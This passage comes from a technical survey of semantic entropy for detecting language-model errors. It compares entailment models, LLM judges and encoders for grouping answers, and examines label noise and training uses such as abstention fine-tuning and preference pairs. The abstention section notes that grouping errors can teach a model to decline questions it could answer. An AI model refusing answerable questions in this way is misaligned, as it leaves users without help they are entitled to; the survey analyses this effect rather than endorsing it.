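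Wordy refusals caused most of the judges' errors in the audits that the paper cites. A judge may classify "I don't know" and a paragraph about why the records are unclear as two different answers, although neither answers the question. The paper's prompt has the judge label every such reply "Unknown", and the researchers left refusals out of the confidence calculation. A system that includes refusals in that calculation needs a similar labeling rule, or it will count differently worded refusals as disagreement about the facts.

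The overall accuracy of about 94% in those audits is close to what Kuhn and colleagues found for DeBERTa on short answers. The tests were different, but they give little reason to use a judge when answers are brief and uniform. Judges have a clearer advantage on kinds of text that entailment models were not trained on.

### Programs

Computer code is an extreme case of such text. Two programs can do the same thing while sharing almost no lines, and changing one character can break a program. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five language models write programs for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database language SQL. For each problem, they compared a main answer and ten further samples.

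DeBERTa-large, used as the comparison model, put all 11 programs into a single group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases, so it could hardly distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. These are false merges, the opposite of the error that occurs with answers of different lengths. Programs for the same task share keywords, variable names and much of their structure, so a classifier that relies on word overlap is likely to group them together. The 512-token input limit may also contribute, since two long programs may not fit within it.

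Bouchard and colleagues then replaced the entailment model with an LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. They asked it whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input, and called the entropy of the resulting groups *functional entropy*. The table shows the range of AUROC over the five models, along with two comparisons that need less compute.

| Comparison | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
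| Entailment model, semantic entropy | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| LLM judge, functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Embeddings made for code, average similarity | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |
| CodeBLEU, which compares wording and structure | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | Not available |

Every replacement did better than entailment groups for nearly every model. On Java, CodeBLEU did about as well as the judge without any calls to a language model.

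The entailment model's output still carried some information. When Bouchard and colleagues skipped the grouping and used the probability that two programs don't contradict each other, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. The probabilities evidently varied with real differences between programs, even though the labels almost never changed. This is the strongest case for graded scores, because the yes-or-no rule discarded nearly all the information.

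Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the programs. Between 93% and 97% of the groups with more than one program contained only programs that behaved alike. For Python this meant identical outputs on the test inputs, and for SQL only that all the queries passed or all failed. False splits were more common. The judge separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs from the main group of programs with the same outputs. For SQL the figure was 42% to 45%, but this is an upper limit, because two queries can pass the same tests and still differ. Functional entropy still reached 0.75 and 0.84 for the two SQL models they checked, so it can apparently rank answers fairly well even when false splits are common.

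The results depended somewhat on the judge. A smaller Gemini model gave almost the same results, while GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUROC of functional entropy by up to 0.034. Judging ten GPT-4o samples for a Python problem cost 0.2 to 1 cent, while generating them cost 3.6 cents. With the cheaper generator Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judging cost more than generating, at 0.9 to 5 cents compared with half a cent for ten Python samples.

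Running the code could also replace the judge. A system would give every sampled program the same inputs and group the programs whose outputs match exactly. Bouchard and colleagues prefer execution when good tests and a safe environment are available, but often they aren't, for example when a query needs access to a private database. Tests can also miss a difference. Two sorting programs that differ only on empty lists will share a group unless one of the inputs is an empty list. No procedure can decide for all programs whether two of them are equivalent, so both judges and tests can only approximate the right groups. The study used execution to check the judge and did not test it as an uncertainty score, so the results don't show how much execution would improve detection.

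### Why the results disagree

Replacing the entailment model helped most where it performed worst, and its performance depended largely on the form of the answers. The table compares results for semantic entropy, or for its discrete version in Chejarla.

| Experiment | Form of the answers | AUROC with entailment | AUROC with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chejarla, TriviaQA and NQ-Open | One short line | 0.808 | 0.824, exact matching |
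| Hoche and colleagues, HotpotQA | Any length | 0.674 | 0.725, trained encoder |
| Hoche and colleagues, TriviaQA | Any length | 0.577 | 0.840, trained encoder |
| Bouchard and colleagues, Python, four of five models | Programs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.83–0.86, LLM judge |

Both figures in the first row benefit from using the models' stated confidence to break ties between questions with equal entropy. Over all six tasks in that study, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy with five samples from 0.765 to 0.824, so without it the first row would probably be several hundredths lower. Even so, the two results on TriviaQA are far apart, and the size of the entailment model can't explain the gap, since Hoche and colleagues used a DeBERTa model larger than the usual one, while Chejarla used a small one. The errors also differ in direction. An entailment model's main error on longer answers is to separate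 ones that agree. It has few chances to do this with one-line answers, so its occasional false merges matter more. Chejarla's rule also accepted every exact match before using the entailment model, so the model could add matches but never remove one.

The alternatives also differ in how much they improve on an entailment model. Hoche and colleagues acknowledge that Farquhar and colleagues found only limited gains from switching between existing comparison tools, but they argue that none of those tools suited the task. Their results fit this explanation. Graded scores built on entailment (0.677 and 0.682) and on an ordinary sentence encoder (0.679) were practically tied, and they differed clearly only after training. But in the code study, an LLM judge with no special training brought large gains, so a general tool can be enough if it can handle the material. The limited loss in *Embedding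 Semantic Entropy* is harder to interpret, because the method's settings were tuned with correctness labels and it might have done worse without them.

Prompting for short answers might achieve some of the same improvement as a new comparison model. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA using ordinary entailment clustering and a prompt that encouraged short answers. Hoche and colleagues' trained encoder reached 0.84 on the same dataset with answers of any length. The figures are only roughly comparable because the models and grading differed, but they suggest that the encoder mostly recovers what entailment clustering loses when answers vary in form. Hoche and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with short answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the models were told to be brief.

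## When is the comparison of answers not what limits detection?

A better comparison step can raise the AUROC a lot, but only if a model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right. Even perfect grouping would not help with models that repeat one mistake in every sample, or with questions that have several good answers, where disagreement does not indicate an error. It would also leave errors in the labels that mark answers as right or wrong, and these errors distort the measured performance of any score.

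### When all the samples agree

Sampling methods assume that the variety among a model's answers reflects how unsure the model is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* calls this *sampling faithfulness*. Grouping the answers accurately by meaning shows how often each meaning appears in the sample, but it doesn't make the assumption true. At a temperature near zero, for example, a model gives practically the same answer every time, even to a question it knows nothing about.

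The same paper measured how much a Qwen model's answers agreed with each other on two-step questions, and on the second step alone when the model was given the answer to the first. The full question can't be easier than its second step, yet the answers agreed more on the full question in 31% of cases. With 16 samples per question, chance must explain some of these reversals, but the rate is high enough to cast doubt on agreement as a measure of belief.

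Training can also make a model's answers less varied. Developers usually start with a *base model*, which continues a text, and turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then on preferences between pairs of answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

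The next table gives results for the first 200 questions, with the same measure.

| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Full assistant training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Example conversations | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | Examples, then preferences | 4.0% | 8.01 |
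| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | Examples, preferences and checkable tasks | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Full assistant training | 5.5% | 7.27 |

Assistant training clearly narrowed Qwen's answers, but the effect was small in the other families and almost absent in Tülu 3. Anyone planning to use a sampling method therefore needs to measure the rate for their own model.

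The rates also depend on how Liu measured them. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" have a character-pair overlap of about 0.7. Liu's cut-off was 0.4, so the measure would put both answers in one group. A sentence encoder put all the answers in one group for 79% of the 790 questions, an even higher rate, but encoders also tend to rate contradictory answers as similar. Liu also limited the answers to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the single-group rate from 32% to 8%.

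Liu then computed semantic entropy for the first 200 questions with three entailment models from the DeBERTa-v3 family. The AUROC was 0.501 with 70 million parameters, 0.512 with 184 million and 0.511 with 435 million. Because a model six times larger brought no real gain, Liu concludes that the uniformity of the answers limits detection. But the entailment models put all the answers in a single group for only 6% to 9% of these questions, and found between 4.7 and 5.4 groups on average. If the answers were as uniform as Liu believes, all three models often separated answers that meant the same thing. Models of all three sizes could share this weakness, so their similar scores don't rule out bad grouping. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the largest model's AUROC runs from 0.42 to 0.59.

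A short calculation shows how much damage unanimous answers can do on their own. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers for which all samples agree, and $r$ the same share for right answers. A wrong answer with unanimous samples gets a score of zero, so at best it ties with a right answer that also scores zero. Even if the score ranks every other pair correctly, the AUROC can't exceed

$$A_{\max} = 1 - w + \frac{wr}{2}.$$

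If 28.5% of both right and wrong answers were unanimous, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.76. At 40%, it would be 0.68. Unanimity at these rates seriously limits detection, but it can't alone explain the AUROC of 0.51. Liu's results for all 790 questions also suggest another problem. When Liu grouped answers by character pairs and kept only the questions with more than one group, semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.572.

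Liu also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had a single-group rate of only 1.0% in the earlier comparison, with up to 200 tokens per answer. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, semantic entropy reached 0.639 with an entailment model and 0.625 with character pairs. This fits Liu's view that varied answers make the score more useful and that the grouping tool matters less. But the answering model and the answer length both changed, so the test can't separate their effects.

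### Repeated mistakes

When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a perfect entailment model correctly puts all ten in one group, and the entropy is zero. Fixing false splits can even hide such errors, because wrongly separating one of the ten answers from the rest would have raised the entropy to 0.33. If the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained works as intended, it too will give repeated mistakes the lowest possible uncertainty.

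*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions, and examined the questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group. Between 14% and 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions because every answer gets the same score.

Their remedy uses *logits*, the raw numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities:

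$$p(x) = \frac{e^{z(x)}}{\sum_{v} e^{z(v)}}.$$

The conversion discards the overall level of the logits. If only two tokens are possible, logits of 12 and 8 give the first a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of 22 and 18. Ma and colleagues suspect that higher logits mean the model had more training on similar material. They therefore score an answer by the average negative logit of the tokens in its group $C$:

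$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_t^{(i)},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $T_i$ the number of tokens in answer $i$. By analogy with physics, they call this quantity energy, and lower energy means less uncertainty.

| Model | Dataset | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of energy, unanimous only | AUROC of semantic entropy, all questions | AUROC of energy, all questions |
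|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese questions | 44% | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.748 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese questions | 23% | 0.589 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

Energy recovers some of the lost signal, though an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 still leaves many repeated mistakes undetected. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theory, which is that the training loss doesn't fix the scale of the logits. The logits behave like energies only because of how the network starts out and how training restrains it. Ma and colleagues also report no manual check of the groups. If the grouping tool joined two different wrong answers, the question would count as unanimous even though the model's answers differed.

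Simpler signals may work about as well. Liu computed the average entropy of the next-token distribution over a single answer, which requires no extra samples. This token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the questions with one group. In the Mistral series, preference training reduced it only to 66% of the base model's level, which may be why it remains useful when the answers no longer vary. The original estimator from Kuhn and colleagues also keeps some token-level information. It doesn't rescale the group probabilities, so a single group with a low total probability still gets a high score.

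*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same weakness in a separate test on TruthfulQA, under different conditions. The test used five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and grouped them with DeBERTa-v3-large. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. A four-to-one split among the five answers would give an entropy of 0.50 in the discrete form, so the samples can rarely have disagreed much. *Probes*, small classifiers trained on the model's internal states, scored between 0.77 and 0.92. They need examples labelled right and wrong, but their success suggests that the model's internal states contain information about its errors that does not appear as variety in its answers.

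These averages are far lower than those in Liu's experiment, where the same type of entailment model found nearly five groups per question. Both experiments produced an AUROC not far above chance, even though there was hardly any disagreement between answers in the first and a lot in Liu's. The cause of a poor AUROC therefore can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

It is also unclear whether repeated mistakes should count against an uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues excluded them by targeting only confabulations. One could go further and argue that a score should report the model's confidence, so that a confident error is the model's fault. *Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty quantification for language models is just unsupervised clustering, rejects this defence because a score that faithfully reports confidence in a false answer "acts as an accomplice to the error",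 and because researchers themselves test their scores against correctness. This is a fair complaint about how people use these scores, but a poor reason to blame the entailment model, which only has to decide whether two answers agree.

A second model can expose some repeated mistakes, as Chejarla's experiment with samples from two models suggested. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) adds the disagreement between models to the disagreement within one model. In tests on five models with seven to nine billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, the sum ranked answers better than disagreement within one model alone. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when the original model agreed with itself. But models with similar training data can share a misconception, and Hamidieh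 and colleagues warn that their uncertainty score will then be too low. The method also has to compare meanings across models, and answers from different models may vary more in style than samples from one model.

In long answers, one mistake can make the next ones look certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used four Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858). A model that has wrongly written that someone was a chemist, for example, tends to add a chemistry degree and a chemistry prize each time it continues the text. The comparison covers only false claims, so if entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, it could still separate true claims from false ones better than these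 figures suggest.

### Questions with several good answers

Disagreement among answers can also make a reliable model look uncertain. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the question "What is a date?" If a model's ten sampled answers describe a fruit four times, a day on the calendar three times and a romantic meeting three times, the discrete semantic entropy is 1.09, although every answer is good. Another model might give the same nonsensical answer ten times and score zero. An entailment model that judges every pair correctly produces both of these scores.

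Ilia and Aziz propose a measure called PROBAR, the share of sampled answers that are adequate. A judge decides whether each answer is a plausible reply under some reading of the question, without comparing it with the other answers. The first model above gets a PROBAR of 1 and the second gets 0.

They tested this on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. For 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, they grouped the sampled answers by hand to compute semantic entropy, marked each answer as adequate or not, and graded the model's main answer. PROBAR with human judgments did much better than semantic entropy with human groups for every model size. Even PROBAR with an automatic judge did better, so no improvement in the entailment model could have closed the gap on these questions.

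The experiment used only fifty questions, half of them answered correctly, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.14. Ilia and Aziz also divided each entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups. This gives a five-to-five split the same score as ten different answers, which may have hurt semantic entropy's performance. PROBAR also has an advantage that grouping lacks, because its judge reads the passage and decides whether each answer fits it, which is close to checking the answer directly. This probably explains why PROBAR also did better on unambiguous questions, where it could catch the model's confident errors.

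The advantage was less consistent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions that the model has to answer from memory. PROBAR did better for every model except the one with 13 billion parameters. Most of the variation in the answers was paraphrase, so the models seldom gave answers with different meanings. Ambiguous questions need not cause this problem if the model settles on one reading.

PROBAR's reliability is limited by its judge, which needs a source of knowledge. If no passage is provided, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, and may make the same errors as the model under test. Ilia and Aziz suggest using entropy and adequacy together. When entropy is high, high adequacy points to a question with many good answers, while low adequacy points to a model that lacks the information to answer it.

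*Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, a May 2026 position paper by Hoche, Corlay and colleagues, states the general point in its title. Hoche and colleagues cite it in their work on comparison models and present better comparison as complementing this criticism rather than answering it.

### Errors in the correctness labels

Researchers seldom check thousands of answers by hand, so the labels behind an AUROC usually come from an automatic grader, whose mistakes affect the result. Random mistakes are the milder problem. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled right are really wrong, a share $b$ of those labelled wrong are really right, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. If the true AUROC is $A$, the measured one is

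$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 10% of the answers graded correct and 10% of those graded incorrect are misgraded, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The better method still has the higher AUROC, but by a smaller margin. Similarly, when Ilia and Aziz replaced their manual grades with GPT-3.5's, the scores with the highest AUROC lost the most.

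Liu's result may suffer from the same effect. A language model with three billion parameters graded the answers, and its labels matched those from TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time. If the mismatches were random errors by the grader, they would roughly halve the distance between the true AUROC and 0.5, so a true value of 0.70 would appear as about 0.61. The share of answers labelled correct also depended on the grader, at 26% with one based on word overlap and 55% with the language model.

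Grading mistakes that depend on the same features as the uncertainty score are worse, because they can change which method ranks highest. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods.

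They trace much of this to answer length. A common grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), and combines the two:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Many experiments count an answer as right if $F$ is at least 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an $F$ of 0.29, so it counts as wrong. If the reference is that full sentence, the answer "The capital of France is Rome" has an $F$ of 0.83 and counts as right. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix neither case. Santilli and colleagues also found that the best threshold varies by task.

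If an uncertainty method also gives long answers higher scores, its errors will match the grader's, and the measured AUROC will rise even though the method is no better at detecting wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues showed this by using answer length as an uncertainty score. It did about as well as serious methods under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when language models did the grading.

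False splits could produce the same illusion, because they raise the uncertainty of long correct answers, which ROUGE-L tends to mark wrong. A method that groups long answers badly could then look better than one that groups them well. Santilli and colleagues didn't test entailment errors separately, so this is an inference from their results on length. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about older comparisons that used ROUGE-L, including those of Kuhn and colleagues, although their prompt encouraged short answers on TriviaQA.

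Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language models used as graders agreed best with the human grades, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference answer to appear in the model's answer. Recall doesn't penalise length, but a model asked for a city could satisfy it by listing several cities along with the right one.

Using the same LLM to group and grade answers can hide errors. If the model can't distinguish KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D, it puts both in one group, which lowers the estimated uncertainty, and then marks the wrong one as correct. The evaluation then records a wrong answer as confident and correct. Santilli and colleagues expect such cases to be fairly rare, but they recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new dataset.

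### Finding the cause on a given dataset

Hand labels for a sample of questions can separate these causes. Ilia and Aziz collected the necessary labels for their 50 questions, and a similar procedure would work elsewhere:

1. Draw a few hundred questions at random. Keep the sampled answers, the automatic groups, the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels, and compute the AUROC.
2. Grade the model's main answers by hand and recompute the AUROC with the same scores. A rise suggests that label errors were hiding some of the method's value. A fall suggests that they were favoring it.
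3. Sort the sampled answers for each question into groups by hand, without looking at the grades or the automatic groups. Recompute the scores and the AUROC, keeping the hand-made grades. The change shows how much the comparison step was costing.
4. Using the new groups, count how often all samples agree on questions the model got right and on those it got wrong. The formula for $A_{\max}$ then gives the limit for any score based only on these groups.
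5. Mark each group as an acceptable answer or not, merge the acceptable ones, and recompute once more. A large gain means that legitimate variety was raising the scores of good answers. This step uses knowledge of the truth, so it can diagnose a problem but can't serve as an uncertainty score.

Suppose the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.65 when the answers are graded by hand, and to 0.73 when they are also grouped by hand. A better entailment model could add at most about 0.08. If all samples agree for 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the AUROC can't exceed 0.82 using the sampled answers alone. Getting past that limit would take token-level signals, a second model or an outside source of facts.

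If grouping the answers by hand in step 3 barely changes the AUROC, a new entailment model is unlikely to help on that dataset. People also disagree about borderline pairs such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", so it helps to have two annotators group the answers to some of the same questions and to compute the AUROC with each person's groups. If the two AUROCs differ by as much as the gain from hand grouping, the dataset needs a clearer rule for what counts as the same answer before anyone can measure how much of the error comes from the entailment model.

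The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07. The difference between two scores on the same questions is usually more precise, because the same easy and hard cases affect both. To estimate the margin of error for the difference, one can resample the questions with replacement many times and recompute both AUROCs on each sample.

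## Can entailment clusters be trusted to select or score training data?

Developers now use agreement between sampled answers in several kinds of training, so a judge's mistakes can affect what the model learns. A false split on a live system causes one unnecessary warning, but the same error in training data can help teach a model to decline a whole kind of question it could have answered. Many papers on this training cite semantic entropy but compare answers with a string match or a prompted language model, so their results aren't always evidence about entailment models.

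### Labels for a detector

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers for every question. To avoid this cost in use, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a small classifier to predict the entropy from a model's hidden state, the vector inside the network at a chosen layer. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed discrete semantic entropy. They then labelled each entropy $H_j$ "high" or "low", using the threshold $\gamma$ that minimises

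$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2,$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages on either side. DeBERTa-large grouped the short answers, and GPT-3.5 grouped the sentence-length ones.

Training probes to predict semantic entropy requires no labels for right and wrong answers. On datasets used in training, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. On new datasets, they did better than the correctness probes by 0.02 to 0.11, but did not match semantic entropy itself. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

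If false splits raised every entropy by 0.2, the threshold would also rise by 0.2 and no label would change. But errors that depend on the form of the answer do change labels. In an earlier example, short answers had an entropy of 0 when right and 0.50 when wrong, while false splits raised the entropy of long answers to 0.61 when right and 1.03 when wrong. If the four cases are equally common, the formula puts the threshold between 0 and 0.50. Every question with long answers is then labeled "high", even those on which all ten answers agreed.

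Hidden states contain information about the kind of question, so a probe could learn this mistake by recognising questions whose answers DeBERTa tends to split. Testing the probe against the entropy labels would not reveal the problem, since those labels contain the same errors. Kossen and colleagues noticed something similar on BioASQ, which has many yes/no questions. These tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe can score well just by recognising them.

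One experiment suggests that the probes respond to more than the form of the question. Adding a passage that contained the answer reduced Llama-2-7B's average entropy on TriviaQA from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the questions were the same and the probe had been trained without such passages.

Even with accurate grouping, repeated mistakes would get the label "low", and such mistakes may be common in models that lose diversity during alignment training. Liu quotes a study that acknowledges this weakness in a similar predictor.

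### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of judges in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each training question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They paired the question with "I don't know the answer" if the discrete semantic entropy was above a threshold, and with the model's usual answer otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs.

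They ran this procedure with DeBERTa as the judge and again with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, requiring entailment in both directions each time. One baseline used an entropy that counts only identical strings as the same, and the other used labels for whether the model's answer was correct.

To score the result, they counted the questions a model answered correctly ($C$) and incorrectly ($I$) out of $D$, and computed a distance from perfect performance:

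$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

A lower distance is better. A model that answers every question has a distance equal to its error rate, and one that always abstains has a distance of 0.71.

| Test | Untuned model | Identical strings | DeBERTa | Llama-3-70B | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 | 0.399 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.438 |
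| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.508 |

The choice of judge hardly mattered for short answers. For sentences, training with DeBERTa's groups made the model worse than no training, while training with Llama's groups improved it. Tjandra and colleagues did not measure the judges' grouping errors, but false splits would produce the same order of results. String matching separates almost any two sentences, DeBERTa separates some that mean the same thing, and a large language model probably separates fewer of those.

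A small calculation shows how false splits could have this effect. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 38% wrong, then learns to abstain on 20% of the questions. If it had answered 70% of those wrongly, its distance falls to 0.354. If it had answered only 40% of them wrongly, its distance rises to 0.412. Abstaining helps only if it removes clearly more wrong answers than right ones.

The threshold can't easily explain the gap between judges. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine values from 0.25 to 2.25 for each judge and kept the one that worked best on 500 questions with known answers. A judge that inflated every entropy equally would have ended up with a higher threshold, so DeBERTa probably ranked the questions less accurately. But the experiment covers only one model from 2024. That model also graded the answers and came from the same family as the better judge, which might have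 favoured that judge slightly.

### A filter that keeps only unanimous questions

An entropy threshold of 0.25 accepts a question only if all ten answers fall into one group, because any split gives an entropy of at least 0.33. A developer might use the same rule to select reliable answers for fine-tuning.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and all ten answers have the same meaning on 600 of them. If the judge fails to match equivalent answers 7% of the time, independently, it splits 48% of these 600 questions, as calculated earlier, and the filter keeps only 312. Suppose the judge also merges all ten answers on 20 of the other 400 questions, even though those answers differ in meaning. These 20 mixed questions make up 6.0% of the data the filter keeps. Without the false splits, they would make up 3.2%, so discarding good questions also raises the share of mixed questions in the remaining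 data.

The losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. If half of the 600 questions need longer answers and all the failures occur there, at a rate of 14%, the filter keeps only 77 of those 300 questions but all 300 of the others. Longer answers then fall from half of the good data to a fifth. A developer who inspected only the questions that passed would find nothing wrong with them.

The same errors do more harm in abstention training. The procedure pairs each of the other 223 questions with "I don't know the answer" instead of dropping it. This repeatedly trains the model to decline questions that it can answer but whose answers it words in different ways.

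### Preference pairs based on agreement

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used agreement between samples to choose the preferred response. They had Llama models from 2023 write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and turned each into a question, and Llama-1-7B answered each question 20 times. Each claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of agreeing answers, and each biography's score was the average over its claims. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the higher-scoring one was the preferred response. This gave up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

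The training made biographies more accurate. Measured by FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, 84.6% of Llama-2's claims were correct, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-1's wrong claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 2.9, but its correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. On medical questions, Llama-1 improved only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

Tian and colleagues did not use an entailment model for the grouping. They compared a string match that ignores common words such as "the" with GPT-3.5 as a judge. They also compared two ways of scoring a claim. The table gives the share of correct claims after training.

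| Comparison | Score for a claim | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Share in the largest group | 0.840 | 0.673 |
| GPT-3.5 | Share in the largest group | 0.794 | 0.668 |
| String match | Entropy | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 0.778 | 0.661 |

The cruder method did better in all four comparisons. Tian and colleagues suspect that string matching errs consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. (They write that string matching underestimates entropy. A rule that separates paraphrases should overestimate it, but the argument works either way.)

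Consistent errors do less harm here because DPO uses only the order of the two scores. Suppose two biographies should score 0.70 and 0.65. If string matching misses a fifth of the agreement in both, the scores become 0.56 and 0.52, and the order is still correct. A judge that scores them 0.66 and 0.68 is much closer to the true values but reverses the preference. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the differences on medical answers are small in one of the two comparisons.

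String matching can also introduce a bias that doesn't average out. It matches names and dates more easily than descriptions, so a biography full of dates may score higher than an equally reliable one that explains what the person did. More generally, training on factuality alone can make models worse in other respects. *FLAME* (2024), which trained models for both factuality and instruction following, reports that fine-tuning similar to that of Tian and colleagues made models more factual but worse at following instructions.

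*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a later selection rule that guards against some of these problems. The preferred response must have a factual precision at least 0.1 higher than the other, and their lengths may differ by no more than 10%. The 0.1 margin would exclude the pair scoring 0.70 and 0.65, whose order a small error can reverse. The length limit makes it harder for a model to improve its score just by writing more or less.

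### Rewards and update sizes

Reinforcement learning uses a judge repeatedly. The model generates answers, the judge helps score them, an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the process starts again with the changed model. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

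An update makes answers with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model trained with GRPO would therefore learn nothing if a filter kept only questions whose answers were truly unanimous.

Grouping errors do the least harm when the groups affect only the size of a training update. *SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers to mathematical problems by comparing them with the known solution, and made smaller updates on questions with high semantic entropy. It grouped answers by whether their final results were identical. A false split would make the model learn more slowly from a question, but it couldn't lead to a reward for a wrong answer.

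Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7% on five benchmarks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 51.4% for the method they started from. It is unclear how much of this gain came from using entropy. With the default setting and a linear reduction, entropy would reduce an update by at most 2% if it stayed below its stated maximum. But the printed entropy formula uses the probabilities of whole answers and has no such maximum, so the actual reductions may have been larger.

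Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. Their training method, EMPO, rewards each answer according to the share of samples in its group, so it needs no known solutions. On mathematics, where simple rules compared the final results, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with known solutions.

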